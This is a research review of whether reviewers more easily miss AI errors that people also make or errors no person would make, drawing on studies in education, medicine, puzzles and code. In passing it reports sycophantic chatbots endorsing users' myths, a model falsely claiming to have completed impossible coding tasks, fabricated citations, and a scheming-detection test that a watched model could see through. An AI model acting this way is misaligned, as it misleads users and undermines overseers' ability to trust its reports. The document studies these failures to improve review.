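# Are human-like or alien AI errors harder for human reviewers to catch?

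## What counts as a human-like or an alien error, and what catching one takes

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an artificial intelligence system produces before anyone relies on it. This person, the reviewer, can accept, correct or reject the output. For example, a teacher might read through a lesson plan from a chatbot, or a programmer might check code that an AI agent wrote. Most such systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to generate more. LLMs make mistakes, and review is useful only to the extent that it finds them.

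One argument is that reviewers miss the errors people also make, because they are likely to hold the same false beliefs. The opposing argument is that reviewers miss the errors no person would make, because they look for mistakes where people usually make them. Judging between these arguments requires a clear idea of what makes an error human-like and what a reviewer has to do to catch an error.

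### A shared myth and a misread clock

A teacher asks a chatbot for resources for the "visual learners" in the class. The request relies on the idea that pupils learn better when taught in a preferred format (visual, auditory or through movement), which researchers have tested many times without finding the benefit. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, put requests of this kind to three free chatbots, which at the time ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The chatbots were wrong 26 to 27% of the time when asked outright whether a popular myth about the brain was true, but they left the same myths unchallenged in 51 to 66% of answers when the myths were part of an ordinary request for help. Moeller and Spitzer (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?*, describe how ChatGPT often just suggested activities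 for visual learners. Few teachers would object, since 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch ones endorsed the learning-styles myth in an earlier survey that Richter and colleagues cite. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current chatbots.

The other case is Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that earned a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. On ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, it answered 50.1% correctly, compared with around 90% for people. This comparison comes second-hand from TinyFish (2026), a software company writing about Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. TinyFish's claim that the same model produced both results is unconfirmed.

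A human-like error is an AI mistake that many people would make on the same item. An alien error is one that almost no person competent in the task would make. Many mistakes fall between the two. The definitions apply to single mistakes, not to scores. A model that scores 50% on clock faces reads clocks worse than people do, but a particular misreading is alien only if nearly everyone who can tell the time gets that clock right.

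### Four senses of "human-like"

"Many people would make it" still leaves room for confusion, because an AI error can resemble a human one in four respects:

- *location*: the AI goes wrong on the items that people get wrong;
- *content*: it gives the same wrong answer that people give;
- *cause*: the same fault of reasoning produces the answer;
- *appearance*: the output reads like the work of a competent person.

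Inferring one of these from another is often unsafe. The visual-learners answer matches the human error in content, but its cause looks different. The teacher believes the myth, whereas the chatbots usually rejected it when asked about it directly and went along with it when a user took it for granted, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. When Richter and colleagues added an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions, the error rate fell to between 14 and 24%, though such an instruction would be unlikely to change a teacher's sincere belief.

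Puzzles show the opposite mismatch between where errors occur and what causes them. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they took a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, had a language model propose small edits to it, and kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. Each program they kept is a candidate for the faulty rule that the solver followed. They applied this method to data from more than 1,700 people and from two models that anyone can download and run, one of them tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

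People and models failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, while between model configurations it was 0.49 to 0.82. But their faulty rules were similar in kind. Both groups settled on rules that were simpler than the right one or that fitted only some of the examples. The most common fault in both was basing the answer on the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost shape when the correct rule was to recolour the rarest. Classifiers that LeGris and colleagues trained to tell human errors from machine errors could not reliably beat chance on the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people do. These similarities may not mean that the errors have the same cause. The method accounts for roughly half of the errors, and a program that reproduces an answer shows which rule would yield it, but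 not how anyone arrived at that rule.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching (2026)* goes further and claims that people and LLMs share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. Part of the evidence is that the two give similar answers item by item, even on prompts that differ by a single word. This agreement shows that their errors occur in similar places and perhaps have similar content. Showing a common cause takes more evidence, because in the learning-styles case two different causes led to the same answer.

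Even errors on the same item can differ in content. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models lists of digits to repeat. Without special instructions, the models recalled twenty digits perfectly, while people averaged 6.88, so the researchers told the models to imitate a person with limited memory. The models then failed at list lengths closer to those at which people fail, but they typically returned a list of the right length with one or two digits changed in the middle. The length was correct in 87% of their wrong answers, compared with 55% of the human ones. Because the models were imitating people, this result is only weak evidence about their natural errors, but it shows that errors can match in location and still differ in content.

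A weaker study suggests the reverse, that AI errors can have familiar content but occur in unfamiliar places. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) tested 178 people living in Spain, aged 16 and over, and three LLMs on myths about autism. The models did worse than people on, for instance, the claim that repetitive behaviours serve no purpose, which only 13.5% of the people accepted, and better on the claim that autism is a mental illness, which 25.6% accepted. The study deserves little weight because it does not give the exact model versions, and its headline human error rate of 36.2% fits poorly with its own item figures, which average about 22% for the myths.

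An error can look human-like but have an alien cause, and its appearance matters most to someone reading the output. Invented citations are one example. *Plausibility as Failure (2025)* lists fabricated sources as one type of LLM error and the repetition of widespread human misconceptions as another. When a claim needs support, a model may supply an author, title, journal and year for a paper that nobody wrote. Scholars get references wrong too, but an honest mistake is usually a wrong year or a garbled title for a paper that exists. A language model produces a reference roughly by generating what one would probably look like, which no careful scholar would do. The cause is therefore alien, but the citation has the right format and plausible names, so it looks like the work of someone who has read the literature.

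### Schneier and Sanders on how AI mistakes differ

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in the *IEEE Spectrum* essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, treat catching mistakes as a security design problem. They start with the safeguards societies already have against human mistakes. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. These safeguards work because human mistakes follow a pattern. People make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and the mistakes cluster, so someone who makes one mistake in calculus is likely to make another. Mistakes also increase with fatigue, and people out of their depth tend to admit it.

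LLM mistakes, on this account, lack those marks. They don't cluster around particular topics: a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They also come with no sign of ignorance, because the model's false statements sound as confident as its true ones. And the models are inconsistent. A model that reasons correctly about what makes a product profitable may still make basic errors about what money is. Reviewers therefore lose the usual hints about where to look and when to be suspicious, and ten sound paragraphs are weak evidence that the eleventh is sound.

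The essay treats some AI mistakes as similar to human ones. Small changes in wording can change an LLM's answer, just as they can change people's answers to opinion polls. Some models, perhaps like human readers, recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Schneier and Sanders see two ways forward. One is to build new checks suited to AI, such as asking a model the same question many times in different words. The other is to train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. The training proposal assumes that people catch human-like mistakes more easily, which is the point in dispute. It would not help teachers who believe in learning styles, for example, because they would not notice a model making the same mistake.

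The essay describes the models of its time, and some of its claims have held up better than others. The claim about randomness looks the weakest. The model configurations that LeGris and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same puzzles, and errors from the more accurate ones followed recognisable rules more often. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports a similar regularity in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Models repeatedly mistook an unfamiliar game for a famous one. GPT-5.5, for example, took a game about key combinations for the arcade classic Breakout. A person who knows Breakout would almost never do that, so the error is alien as well as patterned. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* also gives a success rate of 93% for leading models on a set of professional-level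 cybersecurity challenges, which is hard to reconcile with errors spread evenly across tasks. Still, a pattern that a researcher can extract from thousands of answers may look like chance to a reviewer checking one document. Results from puzzles and games also don't establish whether mistakes cluster by topic in ordinary work such as legal drafting.

The observation that models rarely admit ignorance has held up better. Of the roughly 7,500 chatbot answers that Richter and colleagues collected, 64 amounted to "do not know", and none of those replied to a teacher's practical request. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), citing developers' own documents, reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. An impossible task is an extreme test, though, and in most samples the model made no such claim.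 How often current models flag their doubts in everyday work, and whether they flag the answers that are actually wrong, remains to be checked. Inconsistency also needs to be checked, by putting the same question to a current model many times and counting how often the answer changes.

### Both arguments in one paper

Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They examine a plan to have AI agents take over research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but false assurance that a new system is safe, even if no agent sabotages the work. Much of the research consists of judgement calls that human reviewers systematically get wrong, so some errors will survive review. They give several reasons why errors in research done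 by AI should be harder to spot than errors in research done by humans, and two of these reasons correspond to the opposing arguments about review.

One reason is alien mistakes, which a human researcher would be unlikely to make. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it as scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file name, it has a clue that it is being watched, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it isn't scheming. The mistake takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer who checks the test's logic line by line may never think about the file name.

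The other reason is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain are the ones those judges overlook. This is close to the argument from shared misconceptions, but it differs because people can miss errors they would not make themselves. The invented citation is an example, and it shows that one paper can give both reasons without contradiction, because a mistake can be alien in origin and still go uncaught because it looks human.

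Bowkis and colleagues argue this but report no experiment on which errors reviewers miss. They also grant that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch. They do not say which of the two reasons should weigh more.

### Three steps to catching an error

To compare the reasons it helps to split the reviewer's work into steps. In examination, the reviewer looks at the passage that contains the error. Recognition means seeing that the passage is wrong. Correction means acting on that, by changing or rejecting the output. Let *s* be the probability that the reviewer examines the passage, *r* the probability of recognising the error given that the reviewer has examined it, and *o* the probability of acting given that the reviewer has recognised it. Then

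catch rate = *s* × *r* × *o*

and the miss rate, the share of the AI's errors that pass review, is 1 − *s* × *r* × *o*. The miss rate is distinct from the number of errors that pass. If an agent produces ten times as much work with the same density of errors, ten times as many get through at an unchanged miss rate.

The two arguments concern different factors. A shared misconception lowers *r*, as when the teacher reads the passage on visual learners and finds nothing wrong. If reviewers look only where people tend to fail, *s* falls, and nobody rereads the file name. Correction can fail with either kind of error, for instance when a reviewer notices something odd but defers to the machine.

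The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers examine 80% of the passages with human-like errors, because these errors occur in parts that people find hard, but recognise only 35% of the errors in the passages they examine. For alien errors, they examine only 30% of the passages but recognise 90% of the errors in them. Once they recognise an error, they would usually correct it, at a rate of 90% for human-like errors and 95% for alien ones.

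| Conditions of review | Human-like errors caught | Alien errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.9 = 25% | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 26% |
| Reviewer examines every passage (*s* = 1) | 32% | 86% |
| Reviewer holds a correct answer key (*r* = 1) | 72% | 29% |

Whether human-like or alien errors are harder to catch depends partly on the conditions of review. Under ordinary review, they are about equally hard to catch, for opposite reasons. Human-like errors are much harder to catch if reviewers have to read everything, but alien errors are harder if reviewers have a correct answer key.

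The tie in the top row depends on the numbers chosen. Alien errors are harder to catch when their *s* divided by the *s* of human-like errors is below a threshold, which is the product of the remaining factors for human-like errors divided by the same product for alien errors. Here the threshold is (0.35 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.37, and the ratio of the *s* values is just above it, at 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If reviewers examined 29% of the alien passages instead of 30%, alien errors would be slightly harder to catch.

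In real reviews, the three factors affect one another. Someone told to read every line of a long document reads faster and recognises fewer errors, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of AI research to push reviewers that way. Someone with an answer key may check passages they would otherwise have skipped. The high *r* for alien errors is also an assumption, and it fits a misread clock better than an invented citation, which close reading does not expose because the reviewer has to search for the paper. An alien error that looks human can score low on both examination and recognition.

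A study that gives participants one answer at a time and asks whether it is correct fixes *s* at or near 1. It can test for shared misconceptions, but not for whether reviewers would miss alien errors because their attention was elsewhere.

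## Why errors that people also make can pass review

The argument that reviewers miss human-like errors because they hold the same false beliefs has three premises:

1. Language models absorb human mistakes, from the text they learn from and from the human feedback that later adjusts their answers.
2. A reviewer who holds the same false belief does not recognise the error.
3. Nothing else in the review supplies the knowledge that the reviewer lacks.

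The first two premises together describe a shared misconception, a false belief that the reviewer holds and the model reproduces. All three premises have to hold for the same error. For example, teachers' belief in a myth does not matter if chatbots no longer repeat it, and even if chatbots do repeat it, one colleague who knows better may be enough to stop it.

### Imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two reasons why a language model produces false statements. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. When they asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it answered that coughing can help. It may have given this answer because people repeat the myth so often that the model learned to predict it. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative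 falsehood, a false statement that has a high likelihood on the model's training data. They expected larger models to make fewer errors like the multiplication one and produce more imitative falsehoods.

To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects from health and law to superstition. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass and reflections, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

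Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, so odd phrasing, rather than imitation of human misconceptions, might explain some of the errors. They therefore also tested questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these, which supports the imitation explanation. The human score comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, so it does not show how many reviewers would believe the myths without looking them up.

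These results no longer hold for newer models. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's authors, estimates that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was close to the human level. Larger models no longer did worse, even before post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly with human ratings. Post-training then improved truthfulness substantially. So on this test, human feedback has mostly removed human mistakes, although the first premise lists it as a source of them. One would expect this when raters know that the myths are false. Raters will presumably reward false claims that they believe, but the benchmark can't show how often this happens because it consists of misconceptions its authors had already identified.

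Scores on the benchmark also need careful interpretation. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) says that contemporary models approach the human baseline on the revised version, in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. But nobody measured a human baseline for that version, and style alone can help a model choose the true answer. The paper's simple classifier, trained on six features of style such as length, hedging and the number of negations, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The main clue, according to the paper's project page, is an opening negation, which appears in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. The original multiple-choice version was even easier to answer without the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a small decision tree could reach 79.6% on it.

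Specialist misconceptions are a harder test than popular ones, because fewer people have written corrections. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions about common misconceptions in magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered nine correctly and missed the same question. They may have missed it because the mistake is common in the training text, or because the question is hard. Ten questions are too few to estimate an error rate.

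Exam-style questions probably understate the problem. A reviewer is more likely to see a myth built into an ordinary request for help, and the chatbots that Richter and colleagues tested challenged far fewer myths in such requests than in exam-style questions.

### Do models choose the wrong answers that people choose?

Multiple-choice tests offer a more systematic way to compare errors, because a well-made wrong option reflects a particular misconception. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, gives the example of ½ + ⅓. The right answer is 5/6, but a student who adds the tops and bottoms separately gets 2/5. A model that also chose 2/5 would be making a human-like error in content.

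*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared the wrong answers of ten models of very different sizes with those of students. It used 3,202 questions in subjects including mathematics, biology and physics. Each question had four options and answers from at least 50 students, who were right 60.5% of the time on average. When a model got a question wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49 to 59% of the time, depending on the model. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would do so a third of the time. The largest Qwen model got 435 questions wrong and chose the students' most common wrong option in 59.3% of those cases.

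The resemblance depends partly on the format. Those figures come from showing the model all four options and asking for a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option on its own, the match fell to between 39 and 44%, not far above chance. The models are also openly available ones from 2024, well behind those of 2026. And a reviewer would not necessarily accept the wrong answer that students chose most often. On average, 39.5% of students' answers were wrong, spread over three options, so even the most common wrong option attracted an average of fewer than 40% of students. A teacher marking the work would presumably accept it less often.

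*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) provides indirect evidence against the first premise. When researchers asked several models to write wrong options for test questions, the options resembled one another but generally differed from those that people had written. The evidence is only indirect because writing a tempting wrong answer on request is a different task from making a mistake.

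In medicine, models no longer make most of the mistakes that students make. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* reports that three chatbots from early 2025 scored 93 to 96% on 200 German exam questions, while students averaged 35%. The remaining errors are still more common on questions that people find hard. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* sorted the questions of Japan's national medical examination by how many students got them right. All four models did significantly worse on the difficult questions than on the easy ones, although three still scored above 90% on the difficult ones. In genetics, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. These errors were concentrated in probability calculations and in topics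 where the science is still changing. A clinician whose knowledge is a few years old could easily make the same errors on the changing topics.

The mistakes in models' clinical reasoning can also resemble doctors' mistakes. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applied a list of error types, developed for doctors, to the written reasoning of 17 models and found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most common were stopping the search too soon, settling on a diagnosis too early, and anchoring, which means sticking to a first impression. Invented information was rare. But a list developed for doctors will mostly turn up the kinds of errors doctors make, and a model and a doctor can both be prone to anchoring but go wrong on different patients.

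Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, reviews studies of the security of AI-written code. Pearce and colleagues found exploitable vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote for security-sensitive scenarios. A later analysis of some 331,000 programs from nine models found that at least 62% were vulnerable, and that the models made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem traces these errors to insecure patterns in the public code the models trained on. In a controlled experiment also cited in the review, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those programmers were in effect reviewing the assistant's suggestions, but the result does not show that they accepted the flaws because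 they held the same false beliefs.

On this evidence, the first premise still holds for some errors, though fewer than before. Models now rarely repeat famous myths in direct answers, but they still repeat less well-known misconceptions and myths built into a user's request, and they reproduce bad habits that are common in their training data.

### How much the errors of reviewer and AI overlap

The second premise is almost true by definition if reviewers rely only on what they already believe. In practice, a reviewer who is unsure of a mistaken belief may look it up after seeing it in writing, and one who would have been right without help may defer to the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors who received incorrect recommendations from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours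 of training in using AI. Experiments on how readily people accept human-like advice test the premise more directly than any comparison of answers that people and AI gave separately, though such comparisons show how often the conditions for a shared misconception arise.

The relevant quantity is error overlap, which is how much more often the reviewer and the AI are wrong on the same items than they would be if their errors were independent. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of items and the reviewer, working alone, would be wrong on 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of items. If the reviewer is instead wrong on 60% of the items the AI gets wrong, both are wrong on 6%.

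| Out of 1,000 items | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Only the AI wrong | 80 | 40 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 180 | 140 |
| Both right | 720 | 760 |

The AI's accuracy is the same in both columns, and so is the reviewer's. But if the reviewer catches an AI error exactly when they would have answered correctly themselves, they miss 20% of the AI's errors in the first column and 60% in the second. A test that reports only the AI's accuracy or only the reviewers' accuracy can't distinguish the two situations.

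A common summary of overlap is the correlation φ between two error indicators, each of which is 1 when that party is wrong on an item and 0 when it is right. Let *a* be the share of items the AI gets wrong, *b* the share the reviewer gets wrong, and *j* the share both get wrong. Then

φ = (*j* − *ab*) ÷ √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

For independent errors, *j* equals *ab*, so φ is 0. In the overlapping case, φ = (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.04 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.33. This is half the maximum possible with these error rates. Because the two rates differ, φ would reach only 0.67 even if the reviewer were wrong on every item the AI got wrong.

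φ can be positive even if no one shares a misconception. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that separate programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Ghanem applies their result to a builder and a checker. The chance that a flaw escapes both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across items, which is positive whenever both do worse on the same kinds of item. The figures above can arise this way. Suppose a fifth of the items are hard. The AI is wrong on 42% of the hard items and 2% of the easy ones, the reviewer is wrong on 70% and 7.5%, and their errors are independent within each group. The overall error rates are still 10% and 20%, and both are wrong on the same 6% of items.

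When an AI and its reviewer both fail on a hard item, they may well give different wrong answers. The disagreement gives the reviewer a reason to look again, although the reviewer may still replace one wrong answer with another. When a shared misconception leads both to the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to prompt a check. Studies of overlap between human and AI errors should therefore record which wrong answers each gave, as well as which items each got wrong.

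### What is known about clinicians and language models

Measured figures for professionals are scarce. Amoei and colleagues (October 2026) address this question, but their paper proposes a way for hospitals to measure overlap and has no data of its own. Clinicians would record a diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model would work on the same information, and evaluators would score both against a reference standard. Each case would fall into one of four groups, like the rows of the table above. The hospital would later repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model, because behaviour changes when the two interact.

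The paper illustrates this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases, in which the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.71%. The actual overlap is 2.1 times that, so the authors conclude that the hospital can't count on independent errors. By the formula above, though, φ is only about 0.10. The clinician is also wrong on a fifth of the cases the model gets wrong (1.5 ÷ 7.5), but working alone would have got the other four fifths right. A reviewer can therefore be fairly useful even when the ratio of actual to expected overlap is high. The share of the model's errors on which the clinician is also wrong is more informative for comparing miss rates.

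The illustration also shows how large an audit would have to be. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the two parties are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors are independent would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

We know of no published four-way breakdown of this kind for a hospital's own cases. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* comes close. It tested a group of senior doctors, a group of intermediate-level doctors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 diagnostic cases, and counted a group as right on a case if more than half its members were right. Both groups were wrong on all four cases that the model got wrong. The senior group was wrong on 17 cases in total. If the model's four errors had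 fallen at random among the 40 cases, the chance of all four being among those 17 would have been about 3%. φ between the model's errors and the senior group's is about 0.39.

So in no case could a majority of either group have corrected the model before seeing its answers. After seeing them, the senior group got one of the model's four missed cases right. By contrast, there were 13 cases that only the model had diagnosed correctly at first, and that number fell to four once the doctors had its help. Four errors are very little evidence, and rare diseases are hard for everyone, so the pattern may reflect difficulty more than shared beliefs.

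The evidence from larger samples is more mixed. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues' summary, the errors of doctors and models differed from each other more than the errors of two models did. A doctor is therefore a better check on a model than a second model would be, although the doctor's errors may still be correlated with the model's. In breast screening, where the AI reads images, lesions that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for the AI too.

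Ghanem suggests a measure that doesn't require the reviewer to diagnose errors. An organisation plants errors from an independent source in some of the work, then compares how often reviewers miss those with how often they miss the AI's own. If they miss 60% of the AI's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and something about the AI's errors makes them harder for those reviewers to catch. The comparison is fair only if the planted errors are about as difficult as the real ones.

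### Other sources of the missing knowledge

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because institutions have long practice at correcting the kinds of mistakes people make. But the safeguards Schneier and Sanders describe, such as instrument counts and rotating dealers, mostly guard against slips and dishonesty, where the people in charge know what the right outcome looks like. When a false belief is held throughout a profession, as with the learning-styles myth, the people in charge may hold it too. Training people to question their own judgement isn't a reliable remedy either. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which such techniques failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

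Lists of known misconceptions are more promising. Education researchers have compiled them for decades. Liu and colleagues mention the Force Concept Inventory in physics and collections of the faulty rules that pupils apply in algebra. Such a list makes errors much easier to recognize, because a reviewer only has to notice that a claim is on it, without already knowing that the claim is false. For AI output, the list could be short, covering only the entries that the model still gets wrong, according to its record on known misconceptions. An automatic search could flag the relevant passages before anyone reads them.

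A list of misconceptions can include only those that somebody has already identified, and its entries have to be correct. An outside checker disagreed with the reference answers to 7 of 100 TruthfulQA questions, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checker's mistakes. The reviewer must also trust the list over a long-held belief. A teacher who has planned lessons around learning styles for years may decide that the list is wrong.

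A second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first, because people can share errors too. One method of making software reliable has separate programmers write versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 independently written versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places.

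The learning-styles survey shows how little adding reviewers can help. If 93% of British teachers endorse the myth, two teachers chosen at random will both endorse it 86% of the time, and ten teachers will all endorse it 48% of the time. Even when a teacher dissents, the others may outvote them. Replacing the second teacher with someone from a group in which only 20% hold the belief (an invented figure) would cut the chance that both reviewers share it from 86% to 19%. A reviewer with different training can provide this benefit, such as a cognitive psychologist reading a lesson plan. Littlewood and Miller showed the same for software: programs built by deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But a reviewer from outside the field may miss errors that any teacher would notice, so the outsider has to work alongside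 the usual reviewer rather than replace them.

Some checks do not depend on anyone's beliefs. A program that scans code for known vulnerabilities will flag an insecure pattern however many programmers think it is fine, and a formal proof is either valid or not. Ghanem argues that such tools restore independence for the classes of fault they cover. But they check the work against a specification, which a person usually writes. Suppose a programmer believes that every fourth year is a leap year and asks an AI for a calendar function that follows this rule. If the AI complies and the programmer bases the tests on the same rule, all the tests will pass, even though the function wrongly gives the year 2100 a 29 February.

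## Why errors that people would not make can pass review

Suppose an AI agent gives an accountant a 60-page report on a company, and the accountant has one afternoon to check it, which is too little time to trace every figure to its source. The accountant will probably look closely at the deferred tax calculation, because people often get deferred tax wrong, and at an exchange rate that the agent marked as uncertain. The accountant will probably not check the list of offices. If the agent has placed the Lyon office in Belgium, a mistake nobody at the company would make, the accountant may well miss it.

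The argument that reviewers miss alien errors generalises from cases like this. Reviewers cannot examine everything, so they focus on passages where people tend to make mistakes or that show signs of doubt. AI errors don't cluster in either kind of passage, so many go unexamined. The argument concerns only *s* in the formula for the catch rate, the probability that a reviewer examines the error.

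According to the theoretical paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the underlying problem is that a model's errors are local and opaque, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular passage. Researchers call this uneven competence "jagged".

### How reviewers choose what to check

Whether reviewers can examine all of an AI's output depends on its length. A person can easily read a two-line email from a chatbot, but an agent that works on code or research for hours can produce more than anyone will read closely. The first step of the argument holds for the agent's output.

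There is less evidence on how reviewers choose what to check. People tend to expect an AI to succeed and fail at the same tasks as people do, a tendency that Dreyfuss and Raux have tested in experiments. But this expectation matters only if reviewers act on it, and they can choose in other ways. An auditor, for example, may start with the largest sums because errors there cost the most. The auditor is then no less likely to check alien errors than human-like ones, unless alien errors are rarer among the large sums.

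### Errors on easy questions in older models

The best-known evidence that AI errors turn up where people expect none comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a paper in *Nature*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models (from GPT-3 to GPT-4), ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from the open BLOOM project. The models had to:

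- add numbers of up to 100 digits;
- unscramble anagrams;
- name the largest city within a given distance of another;
- answer science questions, from basic to graduate level;
- transform information, for example by putting a patient's list of drugs in alphabetical order.

To measure human difficulty, the researchers looked for features that matched what people in a survey expected to find hard. These were the number of carries for addition, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the city was for questions about cities. They converted each feature to a scale from 0 to 100, representing people's own estimates of the percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, "ngiotuq" scored 50, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. A scale of expected difficulty suits the argument about attention because a reviewer who has not yet checked a passage can rely only on expectations.

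Accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, in almost every domain and for almost every model. This is evidence against the argument, because a reviewer who checked the hard questions would find more errors there. But the models still made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it was almost perfect only on the easier science questions. In the paper's example, a user might see a model add 50-digit numbers correctly and start to rely on it as a calculator, only for it to fail on "Add 3913 and 92".

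Zhou and colleagues also compared "raw" models, trained only to predict text, with models trained further to follow instructions, often using human feedback. The further training made models more accurate and less sensitive to a question's wording. It also removed most cases in which a model gave no usable answer. Such cases were common in the early GPT-3 models and almost vanished in GPT-4, but plausible wrong answers replaced many of them. The same shift appeared in pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models that differed only in the further training.

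The further-trained models also did worse on a measure called difficulty concordance. A model would score perfectly if it got everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. A reviewer could then safely skip everything below that level. None of the models came close to having such a level.

In a second survey, participants judged whether a model's answer was correct. They typically accepted between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, which relays *Nature*'s news coverage. When Zhou and colleagues plotted this rate against difficulty, it was low enough to call safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is straightforward. The other tasks had no safe range, even among easy questions. Participants could tell when a question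 was hard but still frequently accepted wrong answers to it, and they did not reject more answers as difficulty rose.

This last finding weakens the assumption that reviewers are guided by how hard a task is for people, although most of the participants were not experts and they did not choose what to check. They saw one answer at a time, so when they accepted an error, they had looked at the answer and failed to recognize that it was wrong.

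The study did not include models that reason at length before answering. In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give examples from later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given "myyum", an anagram of "yummy". They picked these examples to show that the problem persists, so the examples don't measure how often it occurs.

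### Why people may trust a capable model with the wrong questions

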